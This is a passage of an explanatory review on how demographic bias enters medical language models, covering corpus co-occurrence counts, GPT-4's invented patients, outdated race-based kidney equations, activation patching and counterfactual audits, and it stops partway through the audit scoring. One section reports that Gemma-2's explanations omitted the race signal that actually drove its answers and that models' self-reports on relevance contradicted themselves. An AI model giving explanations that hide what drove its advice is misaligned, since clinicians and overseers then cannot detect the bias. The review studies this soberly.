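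Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, counted how often racial terms appeared within up to 250 tokens of the names of 89 diseases in The Pile. White terms were the most common for 87 of the 89, usually followed by Black terms, while *Seeds of Stereotypes* had found Black terms ahead overall. The difference could come from the corpora, the keyword lists, or phrases such as "white blood cells", which are very common in medical journals. Chen and colleagues tried software that separates race from other meanings, but it was too slow to run on the whole corpus. Which group comes first depends heavily on how the researchers count. Both studies found that Hispanic terms are scarce.

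Chen and colleagues also had US survey data on how common 15 of the diseases are in each group. Indigenous Americans often had the highest rate and nearly the fewest mentions. That comparison makes the text look more skewed than it is, because the number of mentions depends on a group's size as well as its rate of disease. The table below uses their figures for diabetes and estimates each group's share of all cases by multiplying its rate by its share of the population.

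| Group | Rate of diabetes | Estimated share of cases | Share of racial mentions in The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.6% | 50% | 48% |
| Black | 13.1% | 16% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 13.2% | 25% | 9% |
| Asian | 11.4% | 7% | 11% |
| Indigenous | 23.5% | 2% | 5% |

The estimate is rough because the survey rates adjust for age. Still, white people's share of mentions is close to their share of cases, even though they have the lowest rate. The gap is clearest for Hispanic people, who have about a quarter of the cases and a tenth of the mentions.

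Male terms make up 56% of the gendered mentions of heart attacks in The Pile, while the survey rates (4.0% of men and 2.1% of women) imply that men have about 66% of the cases. On this measure, the link between heart attacks and men is unexpectedly weaker in the text than in the survey. But the survey relies on diagnoses, so it would miss women whose heart attacks nobody recognised.

Some groups are almost absent. Terms for Indigenous people appeared near "perforated ulcer", a hole in the stomach or gut that needs emergency treatment, three times in the whole corpus. Terms for White people appeared near it 108 times. A model can learn almost nothing specific about Indigenous patients with that condition from three passages, though it can still apply what it learned from passages that don't mention race.

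### Do models rank the groups correctly?

Chen and colleagues then tested whether models reproduce the text or the real rates. They wrote ten sentence patterns, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and filled in each disease and group. The scores a model gave to the finished sentences provided a ranking of the groups for each disease. To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of groups:

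τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on The Pile, produced rankings that scored close to 0 for agreement with real disease rates at every model size. Their rankings usually matched the counts of mentions in the training text somewhat better, especially for gender. For race, the group a model ranked first was often not the one with the most mentions, and the researchers call that agreement "generally poor". The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost all 89 diseases, while the text counts put Indigenous people in that position for 86 of them. Simple counts of the training text are therefore a weak guide to what a model learned, even when researchers know exactly what that text was.

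Models with other training text did no better. Across versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, no model scored above 0.35 against real rates, and the median score was −0.05. Neither post-training nor further training on medical text fixed this.

These scores are weaker evidence of gaps in medical knowledge than they seem, because the sentences describe who the patients usually are, while the researchers compared the answers with rates of disease within each group. For example, a model loses points for ranking white people first in the sentence about diabetes, although that ranking is reasonable because most Americans with diabetes are not Indigenous.

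The rankings also barely depend on the disease. Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first, Hispanic people last and women above men for all 15 diseases with survey data. The original Mistral 7B ranked white people first for all 89 diseases in French, but in English it ranked Black people first for 51 and white people first for 38. The scores therefore seem to reflect how well the word for each group fits the sentence at least as much as any link the model has learned between the group and the disease.

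The real rates have problems too. The survey rate for "perforated ulcer" is nearly 6% among white adults, so it must include ordinary ulcers. The rate for chronic kidney disease among Indigenous people is zero, probably because of a gap in the data.

Neither *Seeds of Stereotypes* nor *Cross-Care* measured urgency. A passage saying that Black patients have more heart attacks counts as one co-occurrence, and so does one saying that hospitals make Black patients with heart attacks wait longer. For triage, it would be more useful to count how often words such as "ambulance" or "wait and see" follow the same symptom in texts about different groups.

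### Training the same model on different text

The developers of leading commercial models do not publish their training text. Hansen and colleagues say this of GPT-4. Chen and colleagues left out models available only through a company's servers because they couldn't obtain the scores they needed. RedPajama and The Pile probably overlap with the text these companies use, but any link between the counts and ChatGPT's advice is an inference. How the companies filter and weight their text could also strengthen or remove a pattern.

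Researchers can study cause and effect by training small models from scratch on different text. Maslenkova and colleagues did this with HC4 and two general web collections, SlimPajama and FineWeb. They trained three models on each, with designs based on GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, for nine in total. Each model trained on 89 billion tokens and had between 124 and 179 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with billions in commercial models.

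The test concerned opioids, strong painkillers such as morphine. The researchers took exam vignettes about patients in pain, cut each one off after the sentence that mentioned pain, and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". For 72 cases, they made one version with no ethnicity and seven versions with different ethnic labels. They then compared the probability that the model would name each of nine opioids next:

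ratio = P(drug | case with the label) / P(drug | same case without it)

The final score is the number of opioids that the label made significantly more likely minus the number it made significantly less likely. These scores are for patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native.

| Model design | Trained on HC4 | Trained on SlimPajama | Trained on FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −3 | −1 | −9 |
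| Llama-3 | +9 | +6 | +8 |
| Mistral | +6 | −5 | −3 |

The training text matters, since the label's effect changes direction in the Mistral design between HC4 and the web corpora. But the model's design matters at least as much. When models were trained on the same FineWeb text, the label made all nine opioids less likely in one model and eight of them more likely in another. Nobody could have predicted this difference by reading the corpus, and the researchers don't explain it.

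A model can score negative for both Black and white patients, so a negative score for Black patients doesn't mean that it favoured white patients. The GPT-2 design trained on FineWeb scored −8 for Black patients and −7 for white patients, so naming either group made opioids less likely. The score counts drugs and doesn't measure the size of each change, so nine tiny shifts give the same result as nine large ones.

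The pattern was more consistent for age. All three models trained on HC4 made opioids less likely overall for elderly patients, with scores from −2 to −4, while the three trained on SlimPajama scored between 0 and +5. Journals often warn about the dangers of opioids for older people, so the HC4 models' negative scores may reflect legitimate medical caution in their training text, though the study didn't test this. The same models made opioids more likely for children, which is harder to justify medically.

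All nine models were poor at medicine. One continued a case of worsening chest pain by prescribing an antibiotic, and another by prescribing a heart-lung transplant. The researchers suggest that some of this sensitivity to demographic labels may fade in larger models. The experiment is good evidence that changing the text can change how a model treats a group, but it can't show how a current chatbot treats that group.

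### False claims about pain

Severe pain can put a patient at level 2 of the ESI, so a nurse who underestimates a patient's pain may rate the patient as less urgent than they are.

Kelly Hoffman and colleagues studied one source of that error in 2016. They asked white Americans whether they believed true and false statements about biological differences between Black and white people. The false ones included claims that Black people have thicker skin and less sensitive nerve endings. *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) reports that among 222 medical students and junior doctors, 40% of those in the first two years of medical school believed the claim about skin.

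According to *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*, about half of the students and junior doctors held false beliefs of this kind. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and recommended worse treatment for it. Those who rejected the false claims rated the Black patient's pain higher, and their treatment recommendations showed no racial bias. This suggests that the false beliefs affect these judgments. But the study didn't change anyone's beliefs, so some other difference between the two groups could explain part of the result.

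Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, found in experiments that white and Black Americans, including registered nurses and nursing students, assumed that Black people feel less pain than white people. Their later experiments suggest that this assumption comes from beliefs about status and hardship rather than race itself. If that is right, text about poverty could produce the same error in a model even when it doesn't mention race.

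*Students' perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* traces the assumption to James Marion Sims, a 19th-century surgeon who operated on enslaved Black women without anaesthetic, and suggests that teaching materials have helped it persist. The Pile, a training dataset for language models, includes journal abstracts from a database whose coverage starts in 1946, so the dataset may contain discarded theories alongside the research that replaced them.

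A search for a false claim also finds texts that reject it, so the number of results doesn't show how much support the claim has. Lujan and DiCarlo repeat the statement about thicker skin to reject it, and articles like theirs may now outnumber those that state it as fact. A model that learns well from context could learn that the claim is a known myth. Bias in treatment decisions is harder to correct because nobody writes the false belief down. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* describes a study in which Black patients with broken limbs were less likely than white patients to get painkillers in the emergency room, despite reporting similar pain. The notes for a patient who got none would record the injury and no painkiller, but they would contain no false statement for a reader to find.

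### What clinical notes add

Hospital notes describe real patients in detail, but they cover only some kinds of patients. MIMIC-III, a public collection that researchers often use to train medical models, contains about 2 million notes on people in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) selected 15,892 records from it for *Hurtful Words*, of which 81% were for white patients and 83% for English speakers. Because everyone in the collection was already ill enough for intensive care, a model could learn a lot from it about how such patients get worse, but nothing about which people with the same first symptoms could safely have stayed at home.

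When the researchers trained a model on these notes and used it for 57 prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would die in hospital, its performance differed between groups and was often better for the majority. They also had SciBERT, an older model trained on scientific articles and not on the notes, complete a sentence about where staff sent a patient who had become violent. It chose "hospital" for a white patient and "prison" for a Black patient. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen, but it suggests that scientific writing can carry the same associations as the notes.

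Notes also record what staff thought of their patients. Stigmatising language is wording that doubts, blames or disparages a patient, for example "claims to be in pain" instead of "reports pain". Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that clinicians use it often and usually without meaning to. They also tested how it affects nine models.

It is hard to measure whether staff write this way more often about one group, because the groups may differ in ways that affect the notes. Singh (2026), in *Deadly Stigma*, avoided this problem for weight by comparing patients whose body mass index (BMI), which relates weight to height, was just above or just below 30. These patients have almost the same bodies, but US medical records display BMI and label patients "obese" from 30 upwards. Singh used a language model, with physicians checking its judgments, to find wording that moralised, stereotyped patients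 or undermined their credibility.

The doctors and other staff who used the most stigmatising language overall used it more often for patients just above the cut-off than for those just below. Patients just above it also received less diagnostic effort and were more likely to die in hospital, and the same staff accounted for the rise in deaths. Because patients' health did not change at the cut-off, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of heavier and lighter patients. It covers only weight, so it doesn't show how large the difference is for race or sex.

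The record of which tests staff ordered may affect a model more than disparaging language in patients' notes. A developer could search the notes for disparaging words and remove them, but the notes would still show that staff ordered fewer tests for patients labelled obese. A model trained to continue those notes would learn to predict fewer tests for these patients too.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

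The best-known example of label bias in medicine comes from software that predicted each patient's healthcare costs without using a language model. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined this software, which US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illness, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. Treatment costs $9,000 a year for the first and $6,000 for the second, who gets less care because they struggle to get appointments. A program that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank the second person as needing less help, even if its predictions are perfect. This happened on a large scale because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same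 risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers found this by looking at other signs of illness, such as evidence that a patient's disease was uncontrolled. Comparing the predictions with actual costs would not have revealed it.

Missing tests create the same problem in diagnoses. TechTarget's *Medical testing inequities contribute to racial bias in AI* reports research in which Black patients were significantly less likely than white patients to be tested for conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If nobody tests a patient, the record usually shows no sepsis, and the patient counts as healthy in the model's training data.

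In triage, the recorded answer is the level that a nurse chose. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 117,247 short cases about children. A language model wrote the cases, and each came with the ESI level that a nurse had assigned. The researchers also used 245 cases that experts had selected, about 0.2% of the total, so nearly all the answers came from nurses.

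Sax and colleagues found that in US emergency departments, those decisions are more reliable for some patients than for others. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies of adults and children that found differences in ESI levels or under-triage by sex, race, ethnicity, language and insurance. A difference in levels alone could mean that one group arrives with milder illness. Differences in under-triage are better evidence of unfair treatment, because under-triage means that the nurse assigned a less urgent level than the patient's illness warranted.

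Training would copy such a difference closely. Suppose that, among patients with a certain kind of chest pain who should all get level 2, nurses give it to 80% of the men and 65% of the women. The training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match what the nurses did, so the model learns to give level 2 a probability of 0.80 for men and 0.65 for women. More records of the same kind would only bring the model closer to those numbers.

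Deleting the patient's sex from the records would not correct the labels. With equal numbers of men and women, the model would learn 0.725 for everyone. It would still underestimate the urgency for both sexes, and it would underestimate men's urgency more than before.

Triage records also leave out some of the most urgent patients. Aljohani and colleagues excluded most level 1 cases, along with patients who bypassed routine triage and those whose main problem was behavioural or psychiatric. That makes sense for a tool meant for routine triage, but a model trained on those records would have few examples of children who need immediate lifesaving treatment.

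## How do patterns in the text reach the advice?

The opioid experiment with small models showed that changing the training text can change how a model treats a group of patients, but it didn't show how this happens. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and the evidence for them is very uneven. In the table, "intervention" means that someone changed the proposed step directly and the model's output changed with it. "Correlation" means that the outputs show the pattern the mechanism would produce, though something else could have produced it. "Conjecture" means that someone has suggested the mechanism but nobody has confirmed it.

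| Proposed mechanism | What it could do to the woman with the tight chest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learned association | Make a heart attack seem less likely, because the text links heart attacks with men | Correlation |
| Exaggeration by sampling | Turn a slight preference for "wait" into a firm one | Certain as arithmetic, but little effect when tested in GPT-4 |
| Recall of outdated claims | Apply a belief that medicine has dropped | Correlation |
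| Internal representation of the patient's group | Carry "female" from her message into the judgment of urgency | Intervention, in small models |
| Inference from indirect cues | Treat her job or habits as a sign of her sex | Correlation |
| Intermediate ideas | Link her address to poverty, and poverty to a different illness | Conjecture |
| Post-training that covers only stated labels | Protect her if she writes "woman", but not if only her name shows it | Conjecture, with one test against it |

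### GPT-4's invented patients

The best-known evidence of exaggeration comes from a study of fictional patients. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to describe a patient with each of 18 diseases. They ran ten wordings of the request 100 times each, producing 1,000 patients per disease, and compared the results with US figures.

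When GPT-4 invented patients with sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs, it described a Black patient 97% of the time. About 38% of US adults with the disease are Black. Among its invented rheumatoid arthritis patients with a stated gender, 97% were women, compared with about 66% of real patients. For diseases about equally common in men and women, such as colon cancer, GPT-4 mostly described men.

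It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Someone who has to describe a single patient may reasonably pick the most common kind, and GPT-4 wrote each case without seeing the others, so the cases together can overrepresent the most common group. Triage also depends on a different number, the chance that a Black patient with a cough has sarcoidosis. A model could get that about right while exaggerating the share of sarcoidosis patients who are Black.

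Zack and colleagues gave 19 teaching cases to GPT-4, changing only the patient's race or gender, and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. The rank of the correct diagnosis changed significantly in seven cases. One case described a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first every time for white patients, but only 84% of the time for Black men and 64% of the time for Hispanic and Asian men. In the other responses, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

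In a case of breathlessness from a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety higher for women (average position 7.5) than for men (8.6). It still ranked the clot first for both, so the difference probably wouldn't have harmed anyone. In a heart case, it rated a stress test highly important in 71% of answers about a man and 58% of answers about a woman. No group did worst across all the cases.

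Later models have not clearly improved. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test of invented patients on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering. Across the 18 diseases, o3-mini over-represented Black patients by a median of 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4.

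In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) looked at 15 heart and circulation conditions. GPT-4 overrepresented men among the patients it invented for 14 of the conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did so for 11, by an average of 19 points.

They also took 50 real hospital notes, swapped the patient's gender and asked GPT-4o for a ranked list of diagnoses 100 times per version. Its accuracy differed by gender for 11 patients, and for eight of them it was worse when the patient was female. The largest gap was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst and kill. GPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis at 9.1 on average for the woman and 6.2 for the man. Most of the other gaps were small. In four of the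 11 cases, GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic higher for the woman.

Krieger and colleagues suggest that women's heart symptoms often appear near words like "anxiety" and "stress" in the training text. That is plausible, but they didn't count those words in any corpus. Their experiment shows that the patient's gender changed GPT-4o's diagnosis, but it doesn't show where the model learned to do that.

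### How sampling can exaggerate a pattern

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a product prefers the words that its model rates as likelier. At a temperature of 1, the product uses the model's probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures push the choice towards the favourite. For a choice between two words, where the model gives the first a probability of p, the chance of picking it at temperature T is:

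p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose a model has learned to describe 55% of the patients with some disease as men.

| Temperature | Share of invented patients who are men |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0 | 100% |

If a small majority of the patients in the training text belong to one group, a model run at a temperature of zero will describe every patient as belonging to that group, even if it learned the proportion correctly. This could matter in practice because developers often choose low temperatures for medical tools so that the same question gets the same answer.

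Temperature doesn't explain much of what GPT-4 did, though. Zack and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no substantial difference. Their main results used 0.7. By the formula above, a model that describes Black patients 97% of the time at 0.7 would still do so about 91% of the time at 1, so most of the exaggeration was already in the model's probabilities.

The result is similar for heart attacks. Men account for 56% of the gendered mentions of heart attacks in The Pile and about 61% of real cases, according to the figure Krieger and colleagues use, but 93% of the cases GPT-4o invented. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would raise 56% only to about 59%. GPT-4o's training text may differ from The Pile, but the difference would have to be enormous for sampling to explain the gap.

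### When the text and the output disagree

A group can appear too rarely near a disease in the text and still appear too often in a model's output. Hansen and colleagues found that Hispanic terms appeared near tuberculosis less often than real cases would warrant, yet GPT-4 generated too many fictional Hispanic patients with the disease. This would not happen if models simply reproduced and exaggerated the number of mentions. For Asian patients and hepatitis B, the text had slightly too many mentions, and GPT-4 generated far too many patients.

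Hansen and colleagues describe their results as mixed on whether frequency in the text is the main cause, and offer two explanations. A model may learn a strong association from a small number of passages. One public health page saying that tuberculosis is more common among people born in certain countries could affect a model more than a thousand passages that mention a patient's ethnicity in passing would. A model may also associate a group with a disease indirectly, through another idea such as poverty.

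Predicting a model's behaviour from its training text requires knowing what the passages claim, as well as how many there are.

### Recall of outdated claims

A model can also repeat a specific claim that medicine has abandoned. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each, between May and August 2023. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims about race.

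All four chatbots gave wrong answers about skin thickness, kidney function and lung function. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended kidney equations that adjust for race, even when the question didn't mention race, and defended them with the old claim that Black people have more muscle mass. On lung capacity, the chatbots mentioned race only when the question did. In one answer, GPT-4 put normal lung function 10–15% lower for Black people than for white people of the same age and size.

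The wrong answers often appeared in only some of the five runs, so a user who asked once could easily have gotten a correct answer from a chatbot that would give the next user an outdated one.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem more precisely in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They then fitted an equation of the standard form to each model's answers to find the percentage by which the model raised its estimate for a Black patient.

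| Source of the estimate | Change for a Black patient |
|---|---|
| 2009 equation, now replaced | +15.9% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | +15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | +22.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002) | +0.8% |

GPT-4's figure is so close to the 2009 equation's that coincidence seems unlikely. Claude's is nearer to the 21.2% in the equation before that. But GPT-4's average estimate was 112, while the 2009 equation gives 97 for the same patients, so GPT-4 seems to have kept the racial adjustment without reliably doing the rest of the calculation. That is arguably worse than using the old equation. Han and colleagues also found outdated racial differences in the models' estimates of lung function.

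This is strong correlational evidence that the models learned the adjustment from older medical writing. Proving it would require training the same model again without that writing. Gemini, a model from 2024, largely avoided the error, but Google hasn't explained whether that came from its choice of text or from later training. All three models are now old and differ so much that their results give little indication of what a 2026 model would do.

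### Finding the patient's sex inside a model

The evidence so far compares what goes into a model with what comes out. Researchers can also change the model's internal calculations as it runs, if the developer has published the model.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer calculates new numbers from them. Somewhere in those numbers there must be a record of whether the patient is a man or a woman, or the model couldn't write "he" or "she" consistently. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for that record in OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with a method called activation patching. It works like this:

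1. Run the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and save the activations for the word "Male" at one layer.
2. Ask the model to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis. OLMo normally describes a woman 94% of the time, while the real share is about 76%.
3. Run that request again, but at the same layer replace the activations for the last part of the disease's name with the saved ones.
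4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and see whether "Male" has become more likely.
5. Repeat for every layer and every token in the request.

The researchers scored each replacement by how much of the possible increase it achieved. If p is the original probability of "Male" and p* is the probability after patching, the score is:

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

A patch that raises the probability from 6% to 53%, for example, scores 0.5.

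The last part of the disease's name at layer 18, near the middle of the model, stood out. Inserting the saved activations there at normal strength didn't change the patient's gender. Inserting them at double strength made every invented patient a man and left the rest of the description mostly unchanged.

The activations for "prostate" from a request about prostate cancer had the same effect. They also worked outside medicine, changing "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar jobs. OLMo therefore seems to use much the same internal signal for a patient's sex whether the text states it or a disease implies it.

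Race was harder to locate than gender. Patching a single layer had an effect at layer 4 and again around layers 18 to 20, but the effect was much smaller than it had been for gender. Patching 11 neighbouring layers at once had a larger effect, which suggests that the model spreads information about race over many layers.

Ahsan and colleagues then used patching to test medical judgments. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words showing their gender, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. Inserting "female" instead of "male" raised the share judged at risk by 3.5 percentage points on average. In the original summaries, inserting "Black" instead of "white" raised it by 8.25 points. The average position of the correct diagnosis moved by 0.24 places in a diagnostic case comparing genders and by 0.08 places in another comparing races.

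This is the most direct evidence that a model's internal record of a patient's group can change its medical judgment. But the effects on diagnosis were tiny, and the gender gap may partly reflect a real base rate, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women. Doubling the strength of the activations also puts the model in a state that ordinary text might never produce, so the signal may have less effect in normal use than when someone inserts it.

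### Race and "belligerence"

Two members of the same team, Ahsan and Wallace (2025), followed this up in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate signals, each responding to a narrow range of text. They applied it to two versions of Gemma-2, a Google model from 2024, as the models processed hospital discharge summaries.

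In each version, one signal best distinguished Black patients from white patients. It responded to the terms "Black" and "African American", and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, imprisonment, gunshot wounds and fights with the police.

Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened the signal while the model read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming "belligerent". The share judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller version of Gemma-2 and by 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a signal for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller version and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

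These effects are very large, but they probably overstate the influence of race. The signal responds to gunshot wounds and prison as well as to the word "Black", so it may introduce the idea of violence along with the patient's race, and that idea alone could raise the predicted risk. The experiment does show that the model had linked these ideas, which is troubling in itself.

The signals had much less effect on more realistic tasks. The researchers added "African-American" or "white" to real summaries and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition such as fibroids (growths in the womb). Stating race changed how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", but switching off all the signals related to race changed that preference by less than 3%. In a long medical note, race may be so mixed up with other clinical ideas that no small set of signals represents it, so editing those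 signals would have limited benefit.

### Clues to a group the patient never mentions

People who ask a chatbot about chest pain often don't give their sex or race, but they may mention that they are retired, that they smoke or that they clean offices at night. If a model infers the patient's demographic group from such details, deleting explicit labels such as "female" won't stop the group from affecting the advice.

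Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, tested whether models guess a patient's gender from social details. They took the social histories of 958 patients at a French hospital and removed the signs of gender, for instance by writing "nurse" in both its masculine and feminine forms. Nine open models, released in 2024 and early 2025, then rated each patient from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain.

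Most models linked manual work with men and homemaking with women. Several also linked tobacco, alcohol and retirement with men. Llama-3.1-8B guessed "male" confidently and often, while the Qwen2.5 models tended to avoid guessing. The three models with extra medical training were slightly more biased than the general models they came from. Nine volunteers rated 100 of the same histories, and five of them relied on similar stereotypes.

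Guessing that a builder is a man isn't always wrong, because most builders are men. The study's larger limitation is that Ngo and colleagues asked the models to guess, which people don't normally do when they ask a chatbot whether a tight chest is urgent. The study also doesn't show that the guess affects any medical answer.

Ahsan and Wallace found some evidence that models pick up such clues without being asked to. Only 4.3% of their discharge summaries mentioned the patient's race. Yet when a Black patient's summary was randomly paired with a white patient's, the larger Gemma-2's signal was stronger for the Black patient about 72% of the time. The signal must usually have depended on something other than a stated race, such as the patient's illnesses or circumstances.

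To explain the tuberculosis result, Hansen and colleagues proposed a chain from race to poverty to illness. This remains a conjecture, and word counts can't test it. A better test would be to give the patient's income in every message. If a gap between Hispanic and white patients shrank once both had the same stated income, the model would probably have been using ethnicity as a clue to poverty. If the gap stayed, poverty would be a poor explanation.

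### Does post-training hide bias instead of removing it?

Graders can easily spot an answer that treats a "Black patient" worse than a "white patient", but they are less likely to notice one that changes because of a first name or a turn of phrase. Post-training might therefore teach a model to be careful when a prompt states a demographic label, without changing how it responds to other cues. If so, an audit that only changes the label would miss the bias that most patients face.

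Some older results fit this idea. In the 2023 test by Omiye and colleagues, all four chatbots correctly rejected the claim that white people have larger brains, and GPT-4 rejected racial differences in pain threshold in all five runs. The same models gave wrong answers about skin thickness and kidney function, which attract less public attention. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected the more sensitive answers, but say that nobody outside the companies can tell whether it did.

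GPT-4 also sometimes reversed the usual human bias. Zack and colleagues asked it to rate, from 1 to 5, how far it agreed that a patient was exaggerating their pain. The average was 3.84 for white men, 2.76 for Black men and 2.24 for Black women. Post-training that overcorrected could be the cause, since the false beliefs about pain in medical text don't easily explain these ratings. But in another vignette from the same study, GPT-4 was more likely to suspect prescription opioid abuse in Black men than in women of any group, so any correction was inconsistent.

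The evidence from OLMo is weaker. When Ahsan and colleagues stated the patient's race in the prompt, the gap in predicted depression risk was 4.3 percentage points, about half the gap from patching race into the model directly. For gender, the two methods gave almost the same gap. A model trained to be careful about racial labels might show this pattern. But the patching result for race varied by almost 6 points between wordings, and they tested stated race with only one wording, so the difference between the methods may be noise.

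The best direct test, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), found no sign of the effect. Young and Matthews predicted that models would rate pain lower and recommend strong opioids less often when only a name suggested that the patient wasn't white. They gave four open models six cases of acute pain, either stating the patient's race and sex or using one of two names for each group. They then extended the test to 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and added 50 cases written by clinicians.

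Neither names nor labels made a detectable difference across the panel after correction for the number of comparisons. Every difference in rated pain was less than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the first part of the study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

This is evidence against the conjecture for names and pain, at least in these models, but weaker evidence about other cues. A first name is a weak signal of race and may have had little influence on the models. Young and Matthews cite research outside medicine in which names did put minorities and women at a disadvantage and dialect alone led models to make racist decisions. Different cues for the same group can also shift a model's answers in different directions.

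A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after post-training, using stated labels, names and dialect each time. If post-training only hides bias, differences in advice between groups should disappear with stated labels but remain with names and dialect. Comparing older models with newer ones is a rough substitute. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had little or no post-training of this kind, and both recommended pain treatment differently by race and gender. But newer models are also larger and learned from different text, so any reduction in bias may not be due to post-training.

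### Can a model's explanation reveal the bias?

Many chatbots give reasons for their advice, and some write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A nurse might hope to catch a biased suggestion by reading this reasoning.

Ahsan and Wallace checked whether Gemma-2's explanations revealed the influence of race. Turning up the signal for Black patients had changed the model's predictions of belligerence, so they searched its explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none. In one case, the steered model labelled the patient African American, as the prompt required, but its explanation for answering "yes" cited stress, anxiety and medication, which would have seemed clinically reasonable to a reader.

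Gemma-2 is a small model, and the researchers had inserted race into its calculations artificially. A model's written reasoning might be more likely to mention the role of a detail it had read in the patient's message. Docking and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did mention the role of demographics. In a sample of 20 invented cases, it explicitly chose the patient's race or gender because the disease was "more prevalent in" that group. But the task there was to choose a patient, so the model had to settle on a race, whereas judging whether someone will become violent doesn't require any mention of race.

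Asking a model whether the patient's group mattered is no more reliable. Liu and colleagues found that the answers shifted with the gender of the doctor the model was playing, and could also contradict each other. When the doctor had no stated gender, GPT-4.1 rated the patient's gender as relevant in 20% of infectious disease cases but as necessary for the diagnosis in 40%, even though a necessary detail must also be relevant.

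If a model's explanation cites the patient's race, that is useful evidence that race may have affected the answer, but an explanation that doesn't mention race is only very weak evidence that it had no effect.

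## How is a model tested for demographic bias, and how can a test mislead?

A model's explanation can leave out the detail that changed its advice, so researchers who look for bias mostly compare the advice itself. In a counterfactual audit, they send the model two versions of a case that differ in one detail about the patient, keep the clinical facts fixed, and see whether the answer changes. An audit of the two people with tight chests would have five steps:

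1. Choose the cases. Some should be borderline, because a model will send almost anyone with crushing chest pain to hospital. Leave out cases where sex should change the advice, such as a possible ectopic pregnancy. Each case must also leave the model something to judge. When Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score in their pilot cases, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B copied it every time, so they removed it.
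2. Write the versions. Change "man" to "woman", adjust the pronouns and leave every other word alone. If names signal the group, use several per group, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class.
3. Run each version several times, in random order and in a fresh conversation each time, with the settings that the real product uses. Record the model version and the date, since companies can update a model without changing its name.
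4. Pair each answer about the woman with the answer about the man in the same case, so that differences between cases don't look like differences between patients.
5. Score the pairs.

### Scoring the pairs

Suppose an audit has N pairs and the model gives every patient an ESI level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Let m be the level for the man in a pair and w the level for the woman. The auditor can calculate three scores:

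flip rate = (pairs where w ≠ m) / N

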